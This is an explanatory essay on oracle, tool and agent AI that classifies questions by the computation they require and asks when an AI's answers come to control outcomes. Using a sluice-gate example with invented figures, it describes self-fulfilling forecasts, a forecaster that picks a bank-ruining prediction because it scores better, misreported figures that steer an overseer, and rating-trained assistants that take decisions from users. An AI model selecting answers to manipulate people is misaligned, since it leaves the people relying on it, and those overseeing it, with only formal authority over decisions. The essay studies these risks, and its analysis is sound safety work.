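# Asking an AI for plans, code and policies: when answers begin to control outcomes

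## Oracles, agents and five kinds of question

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions" (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, *Thinking inside the box*, 2012). A person reads the answer and decides what to do. The name comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the early discussion. In complexity theory, the word instead means an imaginary black box that instantly solves a given mathematical problem, as a reader notes in a comment on *Oracle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment.

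A tool AI shows information or suggestions for a person to use or discard, as a route planner does. An agent chooses and carries out actions to bring about some outcome. The contrast comes from Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post about the critique, compares his two definitions. Both systems first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a reader, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. The agent executes the action. The post gives the example of a request to prevent human suffering. Killing everyone would satisfy the request, and so would curing every disease, so it matters a great deal whether a person looks at the options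 before the system acts.

Bostrom later sorted advanced AI into four "castes", which Katja Grace (2014) summarizes in *Superintelligence 15*, her notes for a reading group on his book. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of goals that may lie far in the future. The fourth caste is tools. Grace suggests that two scales underlie the castes: how far the system acts on a set of preferences, and how much say people continue to have in what it does. The castes do not map neatly onto those scales. She notes that an oracle could be a kind of tool, or a kind of genie if it is a goal-driven agent that can act only through its answers, while Arbital classifies all oracles as genies.

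Everyday machines fit the scheme loosely, and people who agree about what a device does can still classify it differently. A commenter on Grace's notes proposed pocket calculators and search engines as oracles, industrial robots and GPS driving assistants as genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars as sovereigns. Karnofsky, however, had used a route planner as his model of a tool.

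An AI that only answers questions looked safer because its keepers have one narrow channel to watch and a person decides whether to act on each answer. Grace, following Bostrom, compares it with a genie inside a strong physical container, and suggests that anyone willing to build such a container may do better to deny the machine access to the world and ask it for blueprints. *Risks and mitigation strategies*, a paper on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, says that oracles appear more benign than genies and sovereigns, but that owners could use them selfishly or destructively and the answers might themselves be dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues likewise conclude that this limited form of AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but remains potentially dangerous.

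Some of the doubt concerns how the system works internally. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, disputed the idea that an AI which only answers questions would need no goals. He argued that the right answers to a hard question are a tiny fraction of the possible replies, so something in the system has to search for them. He thought people overlook this search because telling someone the time does not feel like pursuing anything. The argument is taken further on LessWrong, where a system with the goal of holding correct beliefs is said to have a use for more computing power, and might turn all the matter around it into computers. That last step needs a further premise, because a calculator finds the right sum among endless wrong ones without trying to gain resources. The system must also choose its actions, and not only its beliefs, for the sake of accuracy.

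Even an oracle with no ambitions could be dangerous if people ask it the wrong questions. Grace reports that Bostrom's castes can more or less imitate one another, so they hardly differ in what they can ultimately do. Someone who asks an oracle for instructions and follows them has a slow genie. In *Re: Passive AI*, an exchange about Bostrom's proposal on an early mailing list, one participant already expected only a short interval "before some fool asks one how to build a seed AI", meaning an AI that could improve itself from a modest start. The reply was that there are different options for who chooses the questions, and that putting the best people in charge is difficult on every route to powerful AI. Safeguards can restrict who may ask questions or which questions they may ask, but the second kind requires a way to tell questions apart.

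### A sluice gate and five requests

Suppose a river has a sluice gate just downstream of a town. Shutting the gate backs water up towards the town, while opening it lets the water run down on to farmland. In the flood season, a keeper sets the gate to one of three positions each evening. The table gives invented figures for one night in that season, before anyone has looked at the weather forecast.

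| Gate position (invented figures) | Probability that the town floods | Probability that the farms downstream flood |
|---|---|---|
| Shut | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Half open | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Fully open | 0.05 | 0.60 |

A *factual query* is a question about how the world is or will be, with no action of the asker's in it. The keeper might ask: "How much rain will fall in the hills tonight?" A good answer is a probability for each amount of rain, given the evidence the system has:

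P(x | evidence)

Nothing the keeper does with the gate will change the rain.

A *consequence query* is a question about what would follow if someone took a named action. "If we set the gate half open tonight, how likely is the town to flood?" The keeper has chosen the action, a, and the answer is

P(outcome | do(a))

which the table puts at 0.15. The "do" is a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. It marks that somebody *sets* the gate to that position, as opposed to merely finding it there, and the difference can be large enough to reverse the advice.

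Suppose, again with invented numbers, that heavy rain falls on half the nights of the season. With the gate shut, the town floods on 75 per cent of heavy nights and 5 per cent of light ones, which gives the table's average of 0.40. With the gate fully open, it floods on 9 per cent of heavy nights and 1 per cent of light ones, an average of 0.05. Suppose also that past keepers forecast the rain correctly, opening the gate fully before heavy rain and shutting it otherwise. Their logbook will show floods on 9 per cent of nights with the gate open and 5 per cent of nights with it shut. A system that relied only on these frequencies would wrongly predict that opening the gate makes floods more likely, when opening it actually cuts the risk from 40 per cent to 5. The log can be used to answer the factual query "how often did the town flood on nights when the gate stood open?", but the keeper needed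 the answer to a consequence query.

Research on automated planning uses a version of this request without the probabilities. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) describes a module that works out what a robot or other black-box agent can do by questioning it. Every question is a "plan outcome query", which gives a starting state and a list of steps, such as loading a package onto a truck, driving to another place and unloading. The agent runs the steps in a simulator, then reports how many it could complete and the resulting state. The module supplies the whole plan, and the agent only reports how it would turn out.

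With a *plan query* that changes. The keeper asks for the action, or series of actions, that would achieve a stated goal: "Where should we set the gate tonight to keep flood damage as low as possible?" The system now needs an objective, the measure by which one plan ranks above another. Write V(o) for the value that the objective gives to an outcome o. The answer is then the action with the highest expected value:

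argmax over a of Σ P(o | do(a)) · V(o)

The sum runs over all the outcomes, and "argmax over a" means the action a for which the sum is largest. The formula contains the answer to every relevant consequence query, as well as the values and the comparison across all the actions.

The best plan depends on values as well as probabilities. Let a farm flood count as a harm of 1 and a town flood as a harm of r, and add the two if both happen. The expected harm is 0.40r + 0.02 with the gate shut, 0.15r + 0.10 with it half open, and 0.05r + 0.60 with it fully open. If a town flood is ten times as bad as a farm flood, these come to 4.02, 1.60 and 1.10, so fully open is best. If it is three times as bad, with the same probabilities, they come to 1.22, 0.55 and 0.75, so half open is best. Half open is the best setting for every r between 0.32 and 5; below that range the gate should be shut, and above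 it fully open. A keeper who types "flood damage as low as possible" has not stated r, so the system has to assume a value, which the farmers might dispute.

A *code request* is a request for a program that will run, and have effects, after the system has given its answer. "Write a program that works the gate's motor through the night." The answer is a program, c, and the consequences that count are those of running it:

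P(outcome | do(run c))

Reading c does not affect the river. Programs also vary enormously in their effects. A script that averages last year's rainfall and prints the result is code too, but it will not cause a flood.

Finally, a *policy query* is a request for a rule that gives an action for every situation that the person or device following it may observe. "Where should the gate stand at each river level and forecast?" If π stands for such a rule, the answer is

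argmax over π of E[V | do(follow π)]

where E[V | …] is the expected value of the outcome when someone follows the rule. The number of candidates grows quickly. With three gate positions and five bands of river level there are 3⁵, or 243, different rules, against three settings for a single night. Verma and colleagues use a rule of the same form to run their interrogations. Their "query policy" takes the sequence of answers so far and returns the next question to ask, or an instruction to stop. It steers a conversation where the keeper's rule would steer water, but in both cases the system has fixed the response before the observation comes in.

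Code requests and policy queries overlap. A program that works the motor must contain a rule for when to move the gate, even if nobody explicitly asked for one, so a request for the program is usually a policy query too. A policy query need not be a code request, because the keeper can follow a rule written on paper.

### Who sets the goal, searches, acts and watches

The five requests divide the work between person and machine in different ways.

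| Request | Who supplies the goal | Who searches among the options | Who acts | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | The asker, who need not state it | The asker | The asker | The asker |
| Consequence | The asker, who need not state it | The asker, by choosing which actions to name | The asker | The asker |
| Plan | The asker in outline; the system fills the gaps | The system | The asker | The asker; the system only if someone reports back |
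| Code | The asker in outline; the system fills the gaps | The system | The program | The program, through its inputs; the asker if it keeps a log |
| Policy | The asker in outline; the system fills the gaps | The system | Whoever or whatever follows the rule | Whoever or whatever follows the rule |

The biggest step in the table is from the consequence query to the plan query. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) called Karnofsky's tool a "planning Oracle" and listed four components that any such design would need and that nobody had yet explained how to build. The first works out what the user wants, the second models the world well enough to predict what an action would lead to, the third finds a good plan without trying every possible one, and the fourth explains the result to the user. A consequence query uses only the world model and the explanation, while a plan query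 uses all four. When the keeper goes from asking "what if we open it halfway?" to "where should we set it?", the system must also work out what the keeper wants and search for a plan, and it can get either wrong even if its forecast is correct.

For plans, the last column is less reassuring than it looks, because the asker sees the result only after acting. One remedy is a preview, in which the system describes what its plan would bring about and the person approves or refuses it. A preview is the answer to a consequence query about the system's own plan. Grace doubts that this can add much when the system has misunderstood what people value. A large plan has more effects than anyone could read about, so the system has to summarise, and it will highlight the effects it already predicts somebody might mind. If it can't identify the errors in its picture of human values, it can't identify which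 effects the summary should include. Her argument is about plans that reshape the future on a grand scale. A preview for one gate on one night is short, and a keeper who reads "farms flood: 0.60" knows what harm the plan risks and who would suffer it.

An older taxonomy makes similar distinctions. LessWrong describes this taxonomy, by Luke Muehlhauser from a draft by Daniel Dewey, of systems that inform people and have no goals of their own. A "predictor" takes a body of data and gives probabilities for future data. A "question-answerer" gathers data and computes the answer to a question. An "advisor" answers some version of "what ought we to do?", and the entry treats building a safe one as no easier than building an AI that fully shares human values. The entry also says that the question-answerer may be hard to tell from the advisor. This is unsurprising because the taxonomy sorts machines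 by the questions they receive, and the same machine can receive a request for a rainfall forecast and then a request for a gate setting a minute later. Sorting the requests instead avoids this problem and gives designers a specific kind of request to restrict, as in proposals like Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

### Questions that hide their kind

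The grammar of a request is a poor guide to what kind of request it is. "Is half open the best setting for the gate tonight?" has the form of a question of fact, and a single word answers it. But to answer correctly, the system has to settle on an objective, work out the consequences of all three positions and compare them, which is everything a plan query demands. Conversely, "What should I do to open the gate?" has the form of a request for a plan, but if the manual gives one procedure, the system only has to look it up, because the engineer who wrote the manual has already searched for a good one.

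Even a bare prediction can depend on what the asker does. "Will the town flood tonight?" mentions no action, but the answer depends on the gate, so the system must either assume a position or predict what the keeper will do. If it assigns equal probability to the gate being shut or half open, whatever the weather, it should answer 0.275, the average of 0.40 and 0.15. The keeper may then be alarmed by the forecast and open the gate, so that the forecast no longer applies. The keeper could have avoided this problem by asking two consequence queries, one for each position.

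The kind of a request therefore depends on what a system must compute to answer it correctly. Three familiar questions are somewhat hard to classify this way.

**"What is the fastest route?"** reads like "What is the capital of Peru?", with a definite article and a single right answer. No list of routes exists for the system to consult, though. It must find the r that gives the

argmin over r of E[travel time | do(take route r)]

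where argmin picks out the smallest value instead of the largest. This is a plan query, with the word "fastest" serving as the objective. Yudkowsky points out that a sensible designer would not have the software check every route. The designer would start from a standard method such as A-star search, which extends the most promising partial routes first, using an estimate of the distance still to go. If that proved too slow, a quicker variant would do, and the variant no longer guarantees the best route, only one whose cost is within a known factor of the best. So the reply to "What is the fastest route?" may be a route that is nearly the fastest, and which one it is depends on the algorithm. Nobody's answer about Peru works like that.

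Turning a command into a question does little to change this. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a forum comment, compares telling an agent "Take me to my house" with asking a tool "What's the quickest route to get to my house?" Both machines form a plan. The person who asks the question still does the driving but leaves the search for a route to the machine.

There is nothing sinister about that search. A commenter in the reading group's following session, *Superintelligence 16*, allows that a route planner has an ordinary goal, which is to arrange the pixels on a screen so that they show the shortest route. Changes in the world that leave those pixels the same don't matter to that goal. The commenter also admits that people can describe any process as having a goal, even a nuclear explosion. Asking whether the machine has a goal is therefore a bad way to sort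 questions. A better test is whether the answer requires ranking actions. By that test, "Which route did the ambulance service record as its fastest last year?" is a factual query, because somebody has already ranked the routes and recorded the result.

**"What would an expert do here?"** is a question about a person. Read literally, it is factual, and the answer is a prediction:

P(expert does a | situation)

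If the sluice's logbook covers many similar nights, and experienced keepers opened the gate fully on seven out of ten of them, the system can report that fraction without ranking the options. The experts had already searched for a good option under their own objectives, so a keeper who follows the answer adopts their r as well as relying on their skill. The choice of expert therefore matters a good deal, because a flood engineer on the town's payroll and an adviser to the farmers could read the same table and set the gate differently.

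Predicting what the expert would do is harder on a night unlike any in the log. The system has to reproduce the expert's reasoning, including the comparison of the three positions, so its computation starts to resemble the one behind a plan. The two requests still have different correct answers if experts reliably get this sort of night wrong. The factual query should then return their mistake, while the plan query should return what they ought to have done. An asker who would be dissatisfied with the mistake was making a plan query and using "expert" to mean "best".

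"Which treatment works best?" can be any of the first three kinds of question. A medical student may want to know which drug had the higher survival rate in a published trial, which is a factual query about a document. A doctor choosing between two drugs may want to know what each would do for a particular patient. That amounts to two consequence queries, and the doctor compares the answers. A patient who asks an AI system the same question has probably named no options. The system must decide which options to consider (surgery, a combination of drugs, no treatment) and what "works" means, and it returns the option it judges best.

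Some invented numbers show how the answer depends on what "works" means. Of 100 patients on drug A, 70 are alive after five years and 40 have lasting nerve damage that leaves their hands numb. Of 100 on drug B, 65 are alive and 5 have the damage. Drug A works best if survival is all that counts. Many patients would accept a chance of survival 5 percentage points lower to reduce their risk of nerve damage by 35 points, and for them drug B works best. The reply "drug A" would be correct for the student but could be bad advice for the patient. To find out which question the system answered, the patient has to ask what it measured and which treatments it compared.

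## What it means for an answer to control an outcome

A patient who asks which treatment works best and reads "drug A" will probably take drug A. Although a doctor writes the prescription and the patient takes the pills, which of two short replies the patient reads changes the risk of lasting nerve damage by 35 percentage points, on the invented figures above.

*Influence* is how much an outcome depends on which answer the system gives, regardless of how the system arrived at it. If a sluice keeper tosses a coin each night to decide whether to open or shut the gate, the coin has as much influence over the gate as any adviser could, but nobody would say the coin controls the river. *Outcome selection* means choosing an answer because of what it will probably bring about, which a coin cannot do. A program that works out the best gate setting for every night of the season is selecting outcomes,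 but it has no influence if nobody opens the file where it saves the results.

*Effective control* combines influence with outcome selection, regardless of who carries out the action. A route planner has effective control over a journey if the driver takes every turn it suggests, even though the driver is steering. Influence alone can be dangerous, because people can die in a flood if a widely trusted rain forecast is wrong. But there is no reason to expect the forecast's errors to serve any goal. When a system picks answers for their effects, a mistake in its objective can bias many answers in the same direction, and its search can also exploit the reader's habits.

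### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

Suppose a respected question-answering system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. The prediction makes investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to examine the incentives of such a system. It also gives the reverse case, a share price forecast that would have been right if traders had not acted on it.

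The bankruptcy forecast has influence no matter what produced it. Everitt and colleagues check whether outcome selection could also be involved by drawing the situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph of a system's decision, its reward and the relevant facts about the world, with arrows for causal effects. The answer affects the state of the world because people read it. The reward depends on whether the answer turned out to be correct, which depends on the state of the world. A path of arrows therefore runs from the answer, through the world, to the reward.

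They say there is an "intervention incentive" on some part of the graph if the power to set that part would raise the highest reward the system could expect. Their theorem says that a graph allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from that part to the reward without using any arrow that carries useless information to the decision. The graph alone shows only that an incentive is possible, because with some probabilities the system would gain nothing from setting that part. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy does stand to gain, because a company that fails as predicted makes the forecast correct. The system then has both the incentive and the ability to affect the world. Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" is a proposal to prevent it from ever having both at once.

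An incentive is a feature of the arrangement, and whether the system responds to it depends largely on its training. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two cases. The first is ordinary supervised learning, in which the system learns from examples labelled with the correct answers, such as old balance sheets and a record of which companies later failed. None of the system's guesses can alter that record. Once people start using the system, it goes on answering as if its forecasts had no effect, even if they do. Its prediction might cause a company to fail, but the system did not choose the prediction for that reason.

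In the other case, the developers keep training the system on share prices that emerge after traders have seen its forecasts. A forecast of collapse that causes a collapse then earns full reward, and training strengthens whatever produced it. Training can therefore favor self-fulfilling forecasts even if nobody programs the system to ruin companies and the system never reasons about investors.

A reader who sees only the sentence "this company will fail within a week" cannot tell which system wrote it. One way to look for outcome selection is to change how the answer affects the outcome, then see whether the answer changes to match. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) applies a similar test to a thermostat. If someone wires the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it turns the air conditioner up as the room gets colder, which makes the room colder still. The thermostat moves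 the room toward its set temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same.

Suppose the keeper tells the sluice system that the gate's motor runs backwards, so the "open" button shuts the gate. The system's forecast of tonight's rain should stay the same. Its advice about which button to press should switch if it chose that advice for its effect on the river and accepts what the keeper said. This test works less well for bankruptcy forecasts, because a forecaster that only allows for its own effect on investors, without choosing its figure to produce that effect, would also change the figure if it learned that nobody would read it.

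That difference depends on how many forecasts would be correct once announced. Write f(p) for the probability that the company fails after the system announces a probability of p. A forecast that its own announcement does not spoil must satisfy

p = f(p)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that creditors respond only slightly to the system's forecast, so that f(p) = 0.10 + 0.2p. The single solution is 0.125. Announcing it makes failure slightly more likely than a forecast of zero would, but a system that aims to announce a correct probability can announce only that figure. Such a system influences the outcome and accounts for that influence, but it cannot choose the outcome.

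Suppose a bank's depositors ignore any forecast that puts its chance of failure below 50 per cent, but rush to withdraw their money if the forecast is higher. The bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if they ignore the forecast and a 99 per cent chance if they rush to withdraw. A forecast of 5 per cent would be correct if the system announced it, and so would a forecast of 99 per cent. The bank's accounts can't determine which one the system should announce, so whatever does determine it also largely determines whether the bank survives.

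If the system picks between the two forecasts at random, the bank's depositors are in the same position as the river in the coin example. But developers usually score forecasts, often by penalising the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. The expected penalty for a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the low forecast and 0.0099 for the high one. A system that minimises this penalty, and takes account of how depositors will react, will announce 99 per cent. It chooses the forecast that ruins the bank because the outcome is then easier to predict. This is outcome selection, although nobody gave the system any preference about banks.

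The developers could instead tell the system to announce whichever correct forecast leaves the bank safest. Most people would prefer that rule, and it makes the objective explicit, but the system would still be choosing the outcome. Accuracy alone doesn't keep a forecaster neutral when several forecasts would each come true if announced.

The sluice can have the opposite problem, where no forecast would be right, however well the system models the river. Suppose the keeper opens the gate fully after any flood forecast above 25 per cent and otherwise leaves it shut. On the figures given earlier, a forecast above 25 per cent makes the true risk to the town 5 per cent, while a forecast of 25 per cent or less makes it 40 per cent.

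### Measuring influence in bits

Information theory offers a way to put a number on influence. A channel is anything whose output depends, perhaps unreliably, on its input. Its capacity is the most information that can pass through it:

C = max over P(answer) of I(answer; outcome)

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the answer reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the possible answers.

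Klyubin and colleagues used this quantity in 2005 to define the "empowerment" of an animal or a robot. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the capacity of the channel from what an agent does now to what its sensors register later. Their opening example is a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle in mind, because it adds to what they could do. An agent has zero empowerment if its actions make no difference that it can perceive. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the maximum, log₂ N bits, to an agent that can set any of N distinguishable states at will. If the keeper always puts the gate in whichever of three positions the system's output specifies, the system has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of empowerment over the gate.

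Klyubin's channel ends at the agent's own sensors, so an oracle that never observes what happens after it answers would score zero, even if following its advice had flooded every farm in the valley. To measure the influence of an oracle's answer, the definition must end the channel at the outcome instead.

Take a system that answers yes or no to the question "Should I open the gate tonight?" The operator follows the answer nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise. The uncertainty about a yes/no event with probability p is

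H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the system gives each answer half the time, the gate is equally likely to end up open or shut, and an observer who has not seen the answer faces one full bit of uncertainty. An observer who has seen the answer still has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, which leaves H(0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The answer therefore carries

1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits

This is the capacity, because no other mix of answers gives a higher value. An operator who obeys 90 per cent of the time passes on little more than half as much as one who always obeys. That fraction also depends on what the operator does the rest of the time.

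| What the operator does one time in ten | Capacity from answer to gate |
|---|---|
| The opposite of the answer | 0.53 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 0.71 bits |
| Leaves the gate shut, whatever the answer | 0.76 bits |

An operator who follows the answer only one time in ten, and does the opposite otherwise, also gives a capacity of 0.53 bits. Honest advice to this operator would nearly always backfire. A system that selected outcomes and knew the operator's habits could say "yes" to get the gate shut, and this would work nine times in ten. Capacity is the same for both operators because it measures only how strongly the action depends on the answer.

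Channel capacity does not measure how much is at stake. Suppose a gatekeeper always obeys the system's answer, and the gate can only be shut or fully open. The capacity from the answer to the gate is then one bit. The town's flood risk is 0.40 with the gate shut and 0.05 with it open, so the capacity from the answer to flooding is only 0.14 bits, because the weather accounts for most of the uncertainty. If the system's answers also switch a lamp on the gatehouse between red and green, the capacity from the answer to the lamp is one bit. By this measure, the system has about seven times as much influence over the lamp as over the flooding of the town.

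The difference in expected harm between the worst answer and the best is a better guide to the stakes. If a town flood counts as ten times as bad as a farm flood, shutting the gate has an expected harm of 4.02 and opening it fully has one of 1.10. With an obedient keeper, the system's answer can therefore change expected harm by 2.92 units each night. The difference falls to 2.34 for the operator who does the opposite one time in ten, and to zero for the lamp. Calculating it requires value judgements that the keeper may never have stated, which empowerment was designed to avoid needing.

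Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) that the gap can be arbitrarily large. An assistant maximising a person's empowerment may choose an interface with enormous capacity over details irrelevant to all the person's possible goals, and reject one through which the person could attain every one of those goals. They also consider an interface rewired so that every goal yields the wrong outcome. An observer could still infer the person's goal from the outcome, so the information is intact, but the person never gets what they want. A keeper who didn't know that the motor was reversed would be in this position every night.

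Capacity also measures how much information a system could send, even if it sends none. A system that replies "half open" every evening sends no information to the gate, though it could if it varied its answers. A coin flip scores a full bit if the gate's keeper always follows it, because capacity measures only the influence half of effective control.

### Who really decides

The keeper has the right to ignore the system, but that right may not give the keeper much control. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority within firms, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to pass to whoever has the relevant information.

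In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike to anyone who has not investigated them. At least one would be a disaster, so a superior who knows nothing prefers doing nothing to choosing blindly. Each of them can make an effort to learn what the projects are worth. A superior who succeeds picks her own favourite and overrules any other proposal. If she fails and the subordinate succeeds, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, provided their interests coincide often enough for the proposal to be better than nothing. Let E be the probability that the superior is informed and e the probability that the subordinate is. The subordinate has real authority with probability

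(1 − E) · e

although the superior has the formal right to decide throughout.

Suppose the keeper can judge the right gate setting unaided on 20 per cent of nights, and the system can find one that suits its objective on 95 per cent. If the two are independent, the system has real authority on 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 per cent, of nights. If the keeper learns to read the gauges and can judge unaided on 60 per cent of nights, the system's share falls to 38 per cent, even though the rules have not changed. A veto does not help an uninformed keeper much either, because refusing the recommendation leaves the gate where it is, and on a bad night that may be the worst of the three positions.

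An adviser therefore gains real authority when the decider lacks the time or knowledge to compare the options and doing nothing would be harmful. The decider keeps that authority by having independent information or an easy way to check a recommendation. Aghion and Tirole found that close supervision in firms makes subordinates put less effort into finding good projects, because they expect to be overruled. Supervision presumably does not have this effect on a rain model, which runs the same calculation whether or not the keeper plans to use the result.

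Giving people reasons along with advice may help them decide when to refuse it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) that varied the quality of the justifications an AI system gave for its moral advice. People seldom adopted badly justified advice. But a justification is only a partial check, since a system that selects answers for their effect could select persuasive reasons too.

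Restricting the system to consequence queries, so that the keeper names the options and compares them, leaves the keeper in charge only if the keeper can trust the figures. For a keeper who regards a town flood as three times as bad as a farm flood, half open is the best setting on the true probabilities, with an expected harm of 0.55 against 0.75 for fully open. If the system reports the risk of a farm flood with the gate fully open as 0.06 instead of 0.60, the apparent harm of that setting drops to 0.21, and the keeper opens the gate all the way, even though the system has recommended nothing. If the false figure was a misplaced decimal point, the system had influence, but if it gave the figure in order to get the gate open, it had effective control and the keeper had only formal authority.

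### How often advice becomes action

People seem to act on advice from AI systems. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of this group said they had followed its advice. The figure was slightly higher when the model had access to personal details about the participant (77.7 per cent against 73.6), and stayed above 60 per cent for advice that an automated grader rated high-stakes.

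These rates overstate influence. In a control group that chatted with the model about hobbies, 59.5 per cent also reported following its advice. Some people in both groups may have done what they would have done anyway, or said they followed the advice to be polite. In the worked case, the nine-in-ten operator faces two opposite answers and acts differently on each, but nobody in the trial was randomly given the opposite advice. Randomly assigning opposite advice would measure the channel properly, but it would be hard to justify for questions about illness or divorce.

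Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting difference in well-being between the people who had received personal advice and those who had talked about hobbies. If the participants did act on the advice, doing so did not noticeably improve their well-being, which most of them presumably cared about.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They used other AI models to flag conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. They call this "disempowerment potential" and distinguish it from cases in which the conversation shows that the distortion happened.

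| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality | 0.076% |
| User visibly adopted a distorted belief and acted on it | 0.048% |
| User visibly took an action at odds with their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | below 1% |

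On a sample of this size, 0.018 per cent is about 270 conversations. In some of them, users asked what to say to a partner or a relative, sent the assistant's draft, and came back to say that they immediately regretted it or that "it wasn't me". In others, users asked "what should I do" at each new step or told the assistant that it knew better than they did. By Aghion and Tirole's standard, these users had given up real authority over decisions about their own lives, though they still had the right to make them.

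The confirmed rates are probably too low, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, because a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so. The rates also exclude most forms of influence. Somebody who follows a good plan and is glad of it does not count as disempowered, and neither does a driver who forgets how to navigate without GPS. The study therefore counts only the cases in which answers seem to have determined outcomes against the user's own values or because of a false belief. It cannot show how often answers determine outcomes overall.

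The paper also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers commonly use human ratings to train assistants, and training on these ratings would favour answers that win the user's approval, including some that take decisions away from the user. A model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. The paper notes that the pattern may partly reflect a real wish to defer to someone else.

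Advice has had much less effect where acting on it takes skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a set of laboratory tasks, randomly assigning them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

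So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling the results across all the tasks gave an estimate that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a lower chance of success and one more than doubled. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and their successors are considerably more capable, so AI advice may help more now than it did in the trial.

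Still, it contrasts usefully with the drafted messages. Someone who receives a finished text only has to send it, and the words arrive as the assistant wrote them. The novices had to understand what they read and then carry it out correctly by hand, and they could fail at either step. An answer's influence therefore depends heavily on how much work remains for the person who receives it.

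## Plan queries: the search behind the advice

Drivers let Google Maps choose their routes, yet few people would call it dangerous. Karnofsky based much of his 2012 critique on this observation. He thought an AI that could plan on any subject could work the same way, and would be far safer than one that carried out its own plans.

### Karnofsky's program

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reproduces this part of the critique, describes how Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky believed that practically all software worked like this or easily could. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have listed its top candidates with a score beside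 each.

He had already written the idea as a short program in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Yudkowsky quotes the program in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. The table applies the program's instructions one by one to the sluice gate, counting a town flood as a harm of 10 and a farm flood as a harm of 3.

| Instruction | What it does | At the sluice |
|---|---|---|
| `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` | Turns the request into an objective | "Keep flood damage low" becomes 10 for the town and 3 for the farms |
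| `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` | Takes each possible action in turn | Shut, half open, fully open |
| `prediction_function($action,$data)` | Predicts what the action would lead to | Half open: the town floods with probability 0.15, the farms with 0.10 |
| `utility_function($action_outcome)` | Scores the predicted outcome | −1.80, the expected harm with its sign reversed |
| `if ($utility > $leading_utility)` | Keeps the action if it beats the best so far | Half open replaces shut |
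| `report($leading_action)` | Shows the winner to the user | "Half open", with the forecasts behind it |

Karnofsky did not claim to know how to write these functions. He described the first as understanding what the speaker wants as well as a human would, and the prediction function as making forecasts from data as well as a human would, but on better hardware. The data set is fixed and larger than any person could process. The last line opens a display like Google Maps, which breaks the action into parts and shows what to expect at different times and under different assumptions.

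An agent's program would differ only in the last line, which would execute the top-ranked action instead of reporting it. Karnofsky found this reassuring, because programmers could choose which last line to write. He also saw no reason for a program that only reports to mislead anyone, since it scores the actions and a separate instruction then displays the result, without any aim of getting the user to do something. The program might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be a mistake rather than an attempt to deceive. He thought it "a category error" to describe the program as wanting anything.

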